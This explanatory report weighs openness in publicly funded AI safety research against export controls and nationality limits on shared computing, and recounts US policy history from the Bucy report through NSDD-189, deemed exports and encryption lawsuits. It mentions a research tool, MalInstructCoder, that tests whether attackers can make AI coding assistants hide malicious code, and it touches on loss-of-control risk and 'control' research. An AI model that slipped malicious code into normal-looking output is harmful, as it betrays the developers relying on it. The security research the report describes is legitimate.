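# Open Science, Export Controls and Shared Computing in Publicly Funded AI Safety Research

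## What is being balanced: open research, the spread of dangerous capabilities, and shared computing

Governments in North America and Europe pay university researchers to study how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe, and several also supply the computers for this work. Most of it is fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, unlike proprietary or classified work. Openness is useful because a flaw that one group finds in a widely used AI model affects everyone who relies on that model, and other groups can check the finding only if they can read it and repeat it. The same governments also use export controls, limits on collaboration and, more recently, limits on access to computers and AI models to try to keep hostile states and criminals from acquiring certain AI abilities. This aim conflicts with openness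 when, for example, a foreign researcher asks for time on a publicly funded computer.

### What alignment research needs

Much of this safety work is alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and on detecting when they do not. Projects have quite different needs, so a rule that stops one may not affect another. A lot depends on access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Some developers let anyone download them, which makes the model "open-weight", while others keep them and sell access to the model over the internet.

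Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. They might record the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes a sentence, change a few of them, and watch how the answer shifts. Ordinary chat access does not allow this, so researchers need either the model's weights or a service that exposes its inner workings. The largest models do not fit on the machines that most university groups own. The National Deep Inference Fabric, hosted by Northeastern University, is meant to fill that gap. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) publication *NAIRR at 2 years*, it will let US researchers explore the internal computations of large language models. It uses the DeltaAI supercomputing cluster and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led programme that gives researchers free access to computing time, models and data.

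Evaluators of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could help someone do serious harm. FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads a consortium that does this for the European Commission's AI Office, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists the consortium's tasks as threat models (accounts of how an attacker might proceed), benchmarks and assessments of the most advanced models. Such work needs access to the strongest systems, including closed ones, and people who know the weapons field. It usually needs less computing than training. Its results are the hardest to publish in full, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has to contain some of the right answers. The EU allowed for this when it offered funding for research on evaluating general-purpose AI. The call text in Ideal-ist's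 *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* requires open access to the outputs unless applicants have a legitimate reason to withhold them, in which case they must explain how model providers and policymakers will get the results.

Other researchers, such as Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, study optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can reliably predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The Stanford group's method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards better-behaved models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the group will test the method at meaningful scale, and whether a related change to the model's architecture speeds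 up training and improves performance. This work needs computing time above all. It also shows how closely safety and capability research can overlap, since a faster optimiser would help anyone who trains models, for whatever purpose.

Projects at the far end need hardly any hardware. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, whom the same institute funds, apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Restrictions on computers would barely affect their work, though restrictions on foreign co-authors might.

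### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI ability from those who first have it to other states, groups or individuals. It can happen when a developer publishes weights, a researcher explains a method in a paper, an engineer changes jobs or a thief copies files. Most diffusion is harmless, and much of it is what public science is meant to achieve.

Concern about dangerous capabilities centres on a fairly short list of risks. The AI Office's tender for outside help in assessing general-purpose models devoted five lots to particular risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical risks". British spending follows similar lines. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for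 AI* (2026) includes £165m for defences against biological threats and £130m for two cyber defence schemes. Weapons and hacking rank high because a capable model could give a small group expertise that used to take years of training or the resources of a state. Manipulation matters because software can address millions of people at little cost.

Loss of control is unlike the other risks on the list. It concerns what a system does against the wishes of the people who hold it. Diffusion makes this risk worse because every new holder has to keep the system in check, and some will be careless. But alignment research exists to reduce the same risk, so a restriction that slows both the spread of hacking tools and alignment research could make hacking less dangerous while making loss of control more likely.

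Safety research can produce tools and findings that attackers could use. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR computers to build MalInstructCoder, a tool for testing whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants hide malicious code in normal-looking output. They found a new kind of attack, and publishing it warns the companies that make these assistants but also helps attackers find weaknesses to exploit.

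### Results, people, partners and means

A government that wants to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities through research can restrict four things. The first is results, meaning papers, data and code. The bluntest tool is classification, in which an official declares information secret on national security grounds, and then only people with a security clearance may see it. Since a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, the United States has left unclassified results of fundamental research unrestricted, except where statutes provide otherwise.

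US export law can restrict whom researchers share knowledge with in the laboratory, long before anyone publishes it. An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item, which may be a machine, software or technical know-how, to a particular destination. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for things with both civil and military uses, a university may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States. A "foreign person" is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee.

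Funders can be stricter than the law. AI Forge is a new US programme of university research on AI for national security, which NSF runs with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Under the rules in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Foreign participants, including doctoral students, need approval before the team pitches its idea. Permanent residents need it too, because the organisers count them as foreign, although export law does not. Yet the same rules require the work to qualify as fundamental research and steer teams towards permissive open-source licences, which let anyone in the world reuse the results.

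Restrictions can apply to partner organisations. Restricted-party lists, such as the US Commerce Department's Entity List and the Pentagon's Section 1286 list, name organisations subject to limits. The EU often restricts participation by country instead. According to the guidance in Ideal-ist's *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, the EU's largest current call on safe AI is open only to organisations in the EU and a handful of other countries, including Britain, Canada, South Korea and, since 23 November 2026, Japan. The United States is not one of them. A company in an eligible country whose owners are outside the permitted group may offer guarantees and ask for an exception, unless it is under Chinese control.

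Finally, a government can restrict the means of doing AI work: chips, computing time, software and model weights. It can refuse a licence to export chips, or decide who gets an account on shared public compute, the computers that it pays for and allocates to outside researchers. NAIRR, for instance, serves the US research community. In June 2026, the US government briefly barred foreigners from two AI models.

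The focus of US policy has moved from the results of research towards the means of doing it. In the early 1980s, officials worried mostly about papers. Attention then shifted to foreign colleagues in US laboratories, after 2018 to academics' ties with China, and since 2022 increasingly to chips, rented computing and models. The older rules stayed in force as new ones were added, so one project may now face several kinds of rules at once.

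### Who pays

Public money for alignment research is hard to count because funders mix it with product testing, general AI research and company donations. Britain has the most visible programme. Its AI Security Institute tests models with its own staff and also gives grants, so its budget is an upper limit on its alignment spending. The science department's plan, DSIT (2025), holds that budget flat until 2029/30. The planned amount is enough to maintain current operations and is well under 1% of what the department gives the main national research funder. HM Treasury has since increased the budget.

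The UK AI Security Institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund with public, corporate and charitable backers, including OpenAI, which contributed £5.6m. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and selected 60 projects across eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Whether the fund will continue is unclear. The institute first promised another round for summer 2026, but later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

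The American effort has a more national purpose. DARPA (2026) presents AI Forge as research "unique to national security needs" that companies would not do on their own. The programme covers interpretability, robustness against attack, and "control" (tools that give verifiable evidence that a model stays within set bounds). It has 129 participating institutions but no active projects yet. NAIRR is broader. NSF lists interpretability, security and trust among NAIRR's goals, but the roughly 600 research teams it supports also work on crop pests and cancer treatment. Companies provide many of NAIRR's resources. For the pilot phase, Nvidia pledged $30m in support and Microsoft $20m in computing credits, while OpenAI pledged up to $1m in credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. In August 2026, NSF started a separate programme of regional computing hubs, as ExecutiveGov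 reported.

Canada works through CIFAR, a research institute that manages the federal safety programme. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) described the programme at its launch. Actual awards have been modest, totalling $2.4m in 2025 by the count in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that four Canadian teams joined the British-led Alignment Project with up to $165,000 a year each. The EU's large funding call differs in that the winning project must train its own frontier model as well as do safety research, according to the text reproduced in CORDIS's *EU Frontier AI Initiative*. The sum below therefore pays for both capability and safety work.

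| Funder | Programme | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute, whole budget | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year; a further £120m announced October 2026 | DSIT; HM Treasury |
| UK-led coalition | Alignment Project | £27m, partly private; grants of £50,000 to £1m | UK AI Security Institute |
| US | AI Forge | Up to $1.5m per project in the first cycle, cloud computing extra | GovSignals |
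| US | Regional AI computing hubs (all fields) | $100m | ExecutiveGov |
| Canada | Safety research programme at CIFAR | C$27m | Lowey |
| EU | Frontier AI Initiative call | €44m for one project | Ideal-ist |
| EU | Evaluation of general-purpose AI | €7m for two projects | Ideal-ist |
| EU | AI Office safety tender | €9.08m in six lots | Future of Life Institute |

### The question

Laboratories and grants are already subject to rules such as nationality checks, case-by-case approval and bans on listed partners. A government that applied similar rules to its shared AI computers might hinder international alignment research more than it limited the spread of dangerous capabilities. Whether it did would depend on how much work is done on those computers and on what the people turned away could use instead.

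Nationality rules for shared computing would probably hinder alignment research more than they would hinder misuse. A state weapons programme or well-funded criminal group does not need an academic allocation, because it can buy or rent computers or download an open-weight model. A university team that wants to study the inside of a large model often has no alternative to a public machine, and without one the project may not happen. Able researchers live in many countries, and a safety method that works is useful to developers everywhere, including those in the country that turned its inventor away. The rules would therefore mainly slow researchers who pose little risk, while companies go on building stronger systems.

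The first argument for restriction is that nobody can recall published weights or a technique that has spread, whereas a missed collaboration can often take place later or elsewhere. Public programmes also give away scarce large-scale computing, along with models and expert help. Screening projects by topic offers weak protection, because a better optimiser or a new attack on coding assistants passes as safety research but also has other uses. Foreign researchers denied access to the shared computers could still read the papers, reuse the code and apply to their own governments for computing time. If they can do all that, alignment research loses some speed and convenience, which may be acceptable to prevent even a few irreversible transfers.

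## 1976 to 1985: how the United States came to leave fundamental research unrestricted

The dispute that NSDD-189 settled began with trade. During the détente of the early 1970s, American companies sold the Soviet Union computers and machines for grinding ball bearings, both of which had military as well as civilian uses. By the middle of the decade, there were signs that the Soviet Union also wanted the methods used to make such goods. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, to work out what export controls should protect.

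### The Bucy report

Bucy's task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as transistors. Its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (Defense Science Board, 1976), concluded that officials were spending their time on the wrong cases. Most licence applications concerned finished products, but a buyer rarely learns to make a modern product by taking it apart. A country becomes more capable when it acquires "design and manufacturing know-how", which somebody usually has to teach.

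The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest, followed by licences that include extensive teaching. Commercial literature and trade exhibits ranked lowest. The task force wanted tight control of the active, teaching-heavy methods and far less control of ordinary sales. It warned that nobody can take know-how back once it is out. But it thought a technological lead was "extremely perishable", because a lagging country advances both by its own work and by picking up what has become generally known. It thought controls could prolong a lead, especially after a conceptual breakthrough few people yet understood, but that the leader had to keep inventing.

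The task force paid little attention to universities. It looked mainly at how industrial firms transfer technology, and it considered applied research significant only in selected areas. But it wanted better control over the training of Communist countries' citizens at advanced American technological institutes. That concern became more important as microelectronics changed. Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* describes how physicists were increasingly doing fundamental research alongside the people who developed production "recipes" from it. Congress adopted the emphasis on know-how in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which called for a list of militarily critical technologies. By 1982 the list ran to about 700 pages, and part of it was secret, so some of the people it affected could not look up what it covered.

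### The cryptographers

Academic cryptographers had already come into conflict with the security agencies. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers scheduled a symposium with several papers on powerful new encryption schemes. A letter warned that the speakers and the institute might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, which treats militarily useful cryptography as a munition. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only a home address but turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the institute went ahead, with faculty advisers presenting some graduate students' papers so that their universities would back them legally, and the government did nothing. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director,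 denied any attempt at suppression and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

Other pressure was clearly official. After the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by its computer scientist George Davida, the Patent Office ordered him to keep the principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons, no end date and no route of appeal. The office withdrew it in June 1978, after protests. In 1980 the NSA told NSF, the science funder, that publishing the probable results of two grant proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security. It suggested that they seek NSA funding instead. NSF funded both, but Adleman's grant required that potentially classifiable results be withheld for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. MIT, where Rivest worked,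 objected to that wording and negotiated its own.

A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel then looked for a general solution. It rejected compulsory review and proposed a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. Authors could appeal to a five-member committee, and neither they nor the journals had to follow the agency's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, partly out of fear that a voluntary system would become compulsory. Inman did little to calm that fear. The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Cryptography* (1982) recounted that Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraints if they did not restrain themselves.

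The scheme was mild in practice. Of the roughly 46 papers it had handled by 1982, the NSA saw security implications in two, and the parties settled both cases. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, because the journal received each manuscript at the same time as the NSA. Secrecy also created a security risk, because American businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage. The scheme would have been hard to copy in other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers producing fewer than 100 papers a year, and a government agency that understood the papers and used such methods itself. A field with thousands of authors and no such agency could not expect reviews as quick or as well informed.

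### Export rules reach the campus

Officials in other fields turned to two sets of export regulations, the Export Administration Regulations for dual-use goods and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for military goods. Both could apply to technical data and conversations with foreign colleagues as well as to hardware. In February 1980 the government told the organisers of a conference on bubble memory, a way of storing data, that they needed an export licence to admit scientists from the Communist bloc.

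That December the director of the Pentagon's programme on very high speed integrated circuits raised the possibility of using both sets of rules against the release of unclassified research data, and suggested that only US citizens and immigrants should have access to research the Pentagon supported. The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California replied in February 1981 with the *Letter from Five University Presidents* (Kennedy, 1981), addressed to three cabinet secretaries. They wrote that, if the rules were read this way, a professor could not lecture on the affected subjects with foreign students in the room, and that universities had no staff to police who heard what. If the government wanted to contain the circuit research, they argued, it would have to classify the whole programme, which would drive academics into other fields and leave the country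 "with nothing to protect in the very near future".

The presidents suggested that the Pentagon keep its most sensitive work in its own classified facilities, as before, and leave the rest unrestricted. A Pentagon task force under William Perry later recommended graduated controls, with none on basic research, export rules for commercially valuable or militarily sensitive work, and classification for technology with only a defence use.

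The restrictions also spread to visitors. In December 1981 the State Department asked four universities to limit a visit by N. V. Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert, to theoretical work, with no access to industrial sites or Pentagon-funded research. Stanford refused to receive him on those terms, researchers at all four universities objected, and nobody found a compromise.

The largest confrontation came at a conference of optical engineers in San Diego in August 1982. The Defense Department blocked presentations on national security grounds, citing the Soviet and other foreign scientists who would attend. Wallerstein's history puts the loss at more than 150 of 626 papers. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, a newspaper account by Ackland and Atlas, gives a lower count of more than 90 of some 500. The Massachusetts physicist Hajime Sakai had to drop two papers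 on atmospheric physics, though Sakai said their contents came from the open literature or from the team's own unclassified experiment. Many researchers had less than ten days' notice. Physics Today reported that officers of the optical engineers' society received a Commerce Department telegram about possible export violations only the night before the meeting. The papers were blocked without being classified, so authors who had followed the secrecy rules could not have known in advance that their work was a problem.

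### The Corson panel

By then a National Academies panel was finishing a study of the whole question, sponsored by the Defense Department and NSF. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, chaired the panel. Its members had better access to secret evidence than most academic critics. The CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency briefed all of them at the secret level, and six with higher clearances met again with the intelligence agencies.

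The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) described a large and well-organised Soviet effort to acquire technology. Intelligence officials estimated that Soviet and East European intelligence services had collected about 70% of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union acquired. Most of the rest came through legal purchases and publications, and only "a small percentage" through scientists and students. No agency could show the panel a case in which open scientific communication had damaged national security. The incidents on US campuses involved visitors who worked outside their agreed field, evaded travel limits or, in one or two cases, did clearly illegal intelligence work. The panel could not connect any of these incidents to an improvement in a Soviet weapon.

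This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 70% figure describes who collected the technology, by open as well as secret means, and reveals little about where it originated. It could include a university paper obtained by an intelligence officer. The government had set up its committee to study such losses only in late 1981. To prove harm, an analyst would have had to trace information from an American laboratory through Soviet industry to a weapon, and records of the last steps were fragmentary. The panel itself admitted that its negative finding could be read in different ways. Some suspicions also had little basis. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) noted in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* that some intelligence officers regarded heavy library use as suspicious, although most American researchers also used libraries heavily.

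The panel had other reasons to think universities were a minor channel. Soviet weapons designers were conservative, and secrecy kept them apart from the scientists who could best understand American results. The panel also agreed with Bucy's task force that published science seldom contains the practical detail a manufacturer needs. It concluded that a paper or a seminar gives away little know-how, while a visitor who spends a year working in a laboratory may learn a great deal. If that is right, long stays by foreign researchers deserve more scrutiny than publications, which the San Diego officials had targeted.

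The panel argued for "security by accomplishment" rather than "security by secrecy". The United States would stay ahead by inventing faster, and open discussion helped it do so by exposing errors, preventing duplicated work and attracting able students. In the early 1950s, the free spread of information about transistors had greatly stimulated the American electronics industry. American scientists also needed other countries' results, since US authors wrote only about 37% of the articles in leading journals. Secrecy does not last, either. Once the atomic bomb had exploded, trained scientists everywhere knew one was possible and could make informed guesses about how it worked.

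The panel did not want everything open. It recommended considering classification where government-funded research would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. Between that and ordinary science it saw a few "gray areas", of which microelectronics was the most visible. The National Academies panel would allow restrictions on university research only if the technology met all four of these criteria:

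- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves techniques of process or production.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other possible sources are friendly nations with control systems as secure as the American one.

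A technology could be restricted only if it met every criterion. Research on monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made antibodies of a single type) was moving fast but offered no significant military advance. Aerodynamics had obvious military value but was a mature, slowly changing science. AI research would vary in how many of the criteria it met. A better training algorithm, like the optimiser that the Stanford group is developing, could go from theory to use within months and is close to a production technique. Whether it met the other two criteria would depend on how much a rival gained from it and whether laboratories abroad could supply the same knowledge.

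Even in a gray area, the panel accepted only two kinds of restriction, both written into the research contract so that scientists knew of them beforehand. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part directly in a project, but not from classrooms or buildings. It could also ask to see manuscripts when authors submitted them to a journal and take 60 days to seek changes, but could not order them. The panel said that export regulations should not apply to gray areas in government-funded university research, and that officials should keep count of the restrictions they imposed. It added that, in extraordinary circumstances, the government might keep nationals of specified countries from using resources it provided for specified programmes. A nationality rule for shared public compute would be close to this, except that the panel had in mind named countries and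 programmes rather than foreigners in general.

### The text of NSDD-189

The White House took three more years to settle the matter. In February 1983 it ordered a study of technology transfer policy. Pressure on conferences continued, and by mid-1985 Physics Today reported that hundreds of scientists and engineers had withdrawn unclassified contributions under pressure since 1980. President Reagan's directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), is barely a page long and is dated 21 September.

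Its definition counts research as fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share the results, and a militarily useful subject does not by itself disqualify the work. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, because their results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. The test suits universities, which routinely publish their research. It is less clear how it applies in fields where part of the research community has stopped publishing.

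The directive then states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research, it names classification as "the mechanism". Unlike the Corson report, the directive has no gray areas, no 60-day review and no list of barred nationalities, so on its face a project is either classified or unrestricted.

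Agencies must decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant, contract or cooperative agreement. This requirement serves fairness as much as security, since a university that knows the decision in advance can turn the money down. But agencies must also review their grants periodically for possible classification, so a project that starts unclassified may be classified later.

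The directive's last sentence forbids restrictions on "the conduct or reporting" of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research. The word "conduct" extends this protection beyond publication to how scientists work and, arguably, with whom. The directive does not entitle anyone to a grant, a visa or time on a government computer. An agency could refuse all three without classifying or censoring any results, which is one reason a policy written for papers gives limited guidance on access to computers.

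That same sentence ends with the exception "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Most scientists were relieved at first. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone but noted that its value would depend on how it worked in practice. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described a loophole that emerged from a closer reading of the directive and its accompanying memorandum to cabinet officers. The memorandum also referred to applicable statutes, and it did not mention the need to preserve openness or to be cautious in controlling unclassified information.

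The critics had good grounds, because the export regulations that officials had invoked against the circuit researchers and at San Diego rested on statutes, the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Administration Act. If those laws applied to unclassified university work, a directive that deferred to them could not stop officials from using them as they had before. The same was true of other statutes, including the Invention Secrecy Act, under which the Patent Office had silenced Davida. In the exception's defence, a president cannot cancel an act of Congress by directive, so some such wording was unavoidable. But the White House could still have told officials to interpret the statutes narrowly. Since it did not, much of the protection for fundamental research came to depend on the export regulations, which later gained their own exclusion for it.

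### The bargain and its premises

The case for openness in the Corson report and the directive can be reconstructed from three premises, though neither document sets it out as a formal argument. Technological leads are short-lived, no matter what the leader keeps secret. Open science speeds up the leader more than its rivals. Only a small part of the harmful leakage passes through universities. If all three are true, general restrictions on university research would slow the United States more than the Soviet Union, and it makes sense to classify a few projects and leave the rest open.

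The premise about short leads depends least on the Cold War, since other people make the same discoveries sooner or later in any period. By itself, it does not favour openness, because Bucy's task force started from the same fact and argued for protecting a lead while it lasted. A few months' delay can be useful if the leader uses the time well, so the dispute is about how long a control delays others and how much it slows the leader.

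The claim that openness favours the leader depended on who the rival was. The panel accepted that new findings would reach the Soviet Union, but thought the risk tolerable because American industry turned research into products faster than Soviet industry could. However, some observers argued that the Soviet Union redesigned its weapons more often and so had more chances to build in new ideas, a point the panel had not been able to explore. Openness would give the leader a smaller advantage over a country with a large and quick commercial technology sector.

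The low estimate of leakage through universities depended most on the circumstances of 1982. Very few Soviet scientists worked in American laboratories. According to the National Academies panel, one exchange programme brought up to 50 Soviet graduate students and young academics a year, and the academies' own exchange allowed 50 person-months of visits in each direction. Government committees screened the visitors and could change their itineraries. *The Role of Foreign Nationals Studying or Working in U.S. Universities* (Wallerstein, 1982) puts the number of foreign full-time graduate students in science and engineering in the United States at about 44,800 in 1979. The data did not show their nationalities, but Wallerstein supposed that most came from countries that were not adversaries. US policy at the time was to help China modernise its industry. The panel warned that know-how passes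 through long apprenticeships, so its reassurance would not apply to a rival whose citizens filled many of the places in American laboratories.

New evidence on Soviet collection was already appearing when Reagan signed the directive. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* later recounted that the Farewell papers, a set of internal Soviet documents, showed the acquisition programme had met more than 3,500 specific requests for hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. A Pentagon white paper made the information public in 1985. The total strengthened the case that the Soviet effort was large and effective, but it does not show how much came from universities. The directive called research at universities and federal laboratories "a small but significant target" of Eastern Bloc intelligence, but still favoured openness.

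### Later reaffirmations

The policy remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed. COGR, an association of research universities, told its members in a handout that nobody had revoked NSDD-189. In the same handout, COGR described how the policy's exception for statutes could work in practice. Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites and their scientific payloads, from the Commerce Department's export system to stricter control.

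The Congressional Research Service (2004), which advises Congress, reported that selective classification was still the method used to protect research results, but found no consensus that it was the best one. By then the publications causing concern were in biology, a field that neither classification nor export control had traditionally covered. The government was setting up an advisory board to help judge whether proposed projects posed a biosecurity threat.

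The Pentagon, whose officials had blocked the San Diego papers, reaffirmed NSDD-189 twice. In June 2008 it sent the military departments and defence agencies a memorandum on "Contracted Fundamental Research" with the directive attached. The Association of American Universities published the memorandum under the heading *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The Pentagon issued a second memorandum, "Fundamental Research", in May 2010, and its acquisition rules cite both.

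## 1994 to 2011: when teaching a foreign colleague counts as an export

NSDD-189 deferred to the statutes, and the Commerce Department applied its export statute to knowledge as well as goods. Until 1994, sharing technical data inside the United States counted as an export only if the person sharing it knew or intended that the data would go abroad. The department dropped that condition in 1994, and giving controlled know-how to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory has since counted as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country.

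The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General later tried to find out why the department had made the change, but very few records existed (*Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology*, 2004). A former lawyer for the export bureau recalled that industry had wanted clearer language. The new wording was clearer because employers no longer had to guess anyone's intentions, but it also applied to many more people. The rationale was that foreigners may eventually go home and take what they have learned.

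### Five questions

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the regulations for the Commerce Department, has since reworded the rule without changing its basic design. A university has to answer five questions to find out whether it needs a licence.

1. Is it technology or source code? Technology includes manuals, designs, training and working knowledge. Source code is a program in the form that people write and read. Object code, the form a machine runs, does not count, and nor does the machine itself.
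2. Is it controlled? The regulations leave out published material and most results of open research. For what remains, the Commerce Control List and a chart of countries show which technology needs a licence for which destination.
3. Has anyone released it? Under the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, this happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. A laboratory tour that reveals nothing technical is not a release.
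4. Is the recipient a foreign person in the legal sense? A permanent resident, for example, is not.
5. Which country counts? The university must ask whether it would need a licence to send the same technology to the recipient's country.

Section 734.13 of the Commerce rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, defines "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". An engineer born in Iran who has become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The arms rules are stricter because, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, they count every country where the person has held citizenship. A release to the same colleague may therefore need a licence under the arms rules but not under the Commerce rules.

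Letting a foreign student run programs on an American supercomputer is not ordinarily a deemed export, because the rule concerns knowledge. Officials did not take up remote access to computers and AI models until much later.

### What the research exclusion covers

Section 734.8 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes most university research from the regulations. It covers technology and software that "arises during, or results from, fundamental research and is intended to be published". The researchers need only intend to publish and be free to do so. A team can therefore discuss unpublished results with a foreign member, even if no journal ever accepts the paper. The regulations separately exclude what a university teaches in its catalogue courses and their teaching laboratories.

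The exclusion covers a project's results, but not controlled technology released to the team for the research, such as a company's confidential designs. It also does not cover equipment, so a university that ships a controlled instrument abroad may need a licence even if every result is public.

Restrictions on publication can also end the exclusion. A sponsor may check a manuscript for secrets it has shared, or delay publication briefly to protect a patent. But if the researchers let the sponsor veto their findings, the findings do not count as intended for publication until the veto expires or the sponsor lifts it.

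Limits on nationality are harder to interpret. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* says the exclusion applies only if staff have accepted no citizenship-based restrictions on who may join the team. The bureau's own notes are less strict about government-funded work. If the government restricts foreigners' participation, the results still qualify once the team has met every such condition and is free to publish. That may explain how AI Forge can require approval for foreign participants, which may exclude some of them, and still insist that its projects are fundamental research.

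### A student, a fermenter and a manual

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student without permanent residence joins an American laboratory that grows bacteria in a 250-litre fermenter. The Commerce Control List covers technology for fermenters of 20 litres or more because they could be used in biological warfare. The student starts by reading a journal article about the laboratory's methods. The regulations don't cover the article because it is published. They also don't cover a manuscript that a colleague has submitted to a journal and shares with the group.

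Next the student learns to run the fermenter. The exclusion covers the experiment's results but not the existing know-how for operating the machine, so the laboratory has to decide whether it is releasing controlled "use" technology. The regulations define use as "operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing", and the bureau counts technology as "use" only if it covers all six. A student who can start the fermenter, monitor it and do routine checks has learned at most two of these, so the laboratory needs no licence.

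Even complete servicing instructions might not require a license. According to *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the controls on use technology cover only the part that is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that put the fermenter on the control list. Instructions that would not help anyone copy or improve the fermenter are probably not controlled, unless its operation relates directly to making a weapon.

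Then the fermenter's manufacturer, which sponsors the project, sends a proprietary manual with design details. The manual is unpublished and did not come from the research. The University of Hawaii calls such material "input data" and warns researchers that it may remain restricted even when their results are open. If the list controls those details for China, the university needs a licence before the student reads the manual. The student can still run the fermenter and publish the experiment.

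### Encryption source code in court

Publishing software usually removes it from export controls, but encryption software has been an exception. In the 1990s, three Americans challenged this exception under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The government then moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, which still required a licence for source code in electronic form. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges found those rules unconstitutional too, largely because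 they gave officials too much discretion and authors too few safeguards. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules for publicly available source code.

Philip Karn, an engineer, had less success. The State Department let him export a textbook on cryptography but not a disk containing the source code printed in it. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington upheld the decision, reasoning that the government was regulating what the code could do and not the ideas in it. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that national security could sometimes outweigh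 that protection. It sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider under the relaxed export rules.

None of these cases produced a final ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish code. The regulations still contain the distinction on which Karn lost. They exempt a printed book of encryption source code, but the same code on a disk may not be exempt. Researchers who post other kinds of software can rely on the ordinary exclusion for published material, which is safer than an unsettled constitutional argument, although the bureau wrote that exclusion and could narrow it.

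### The fight over one word

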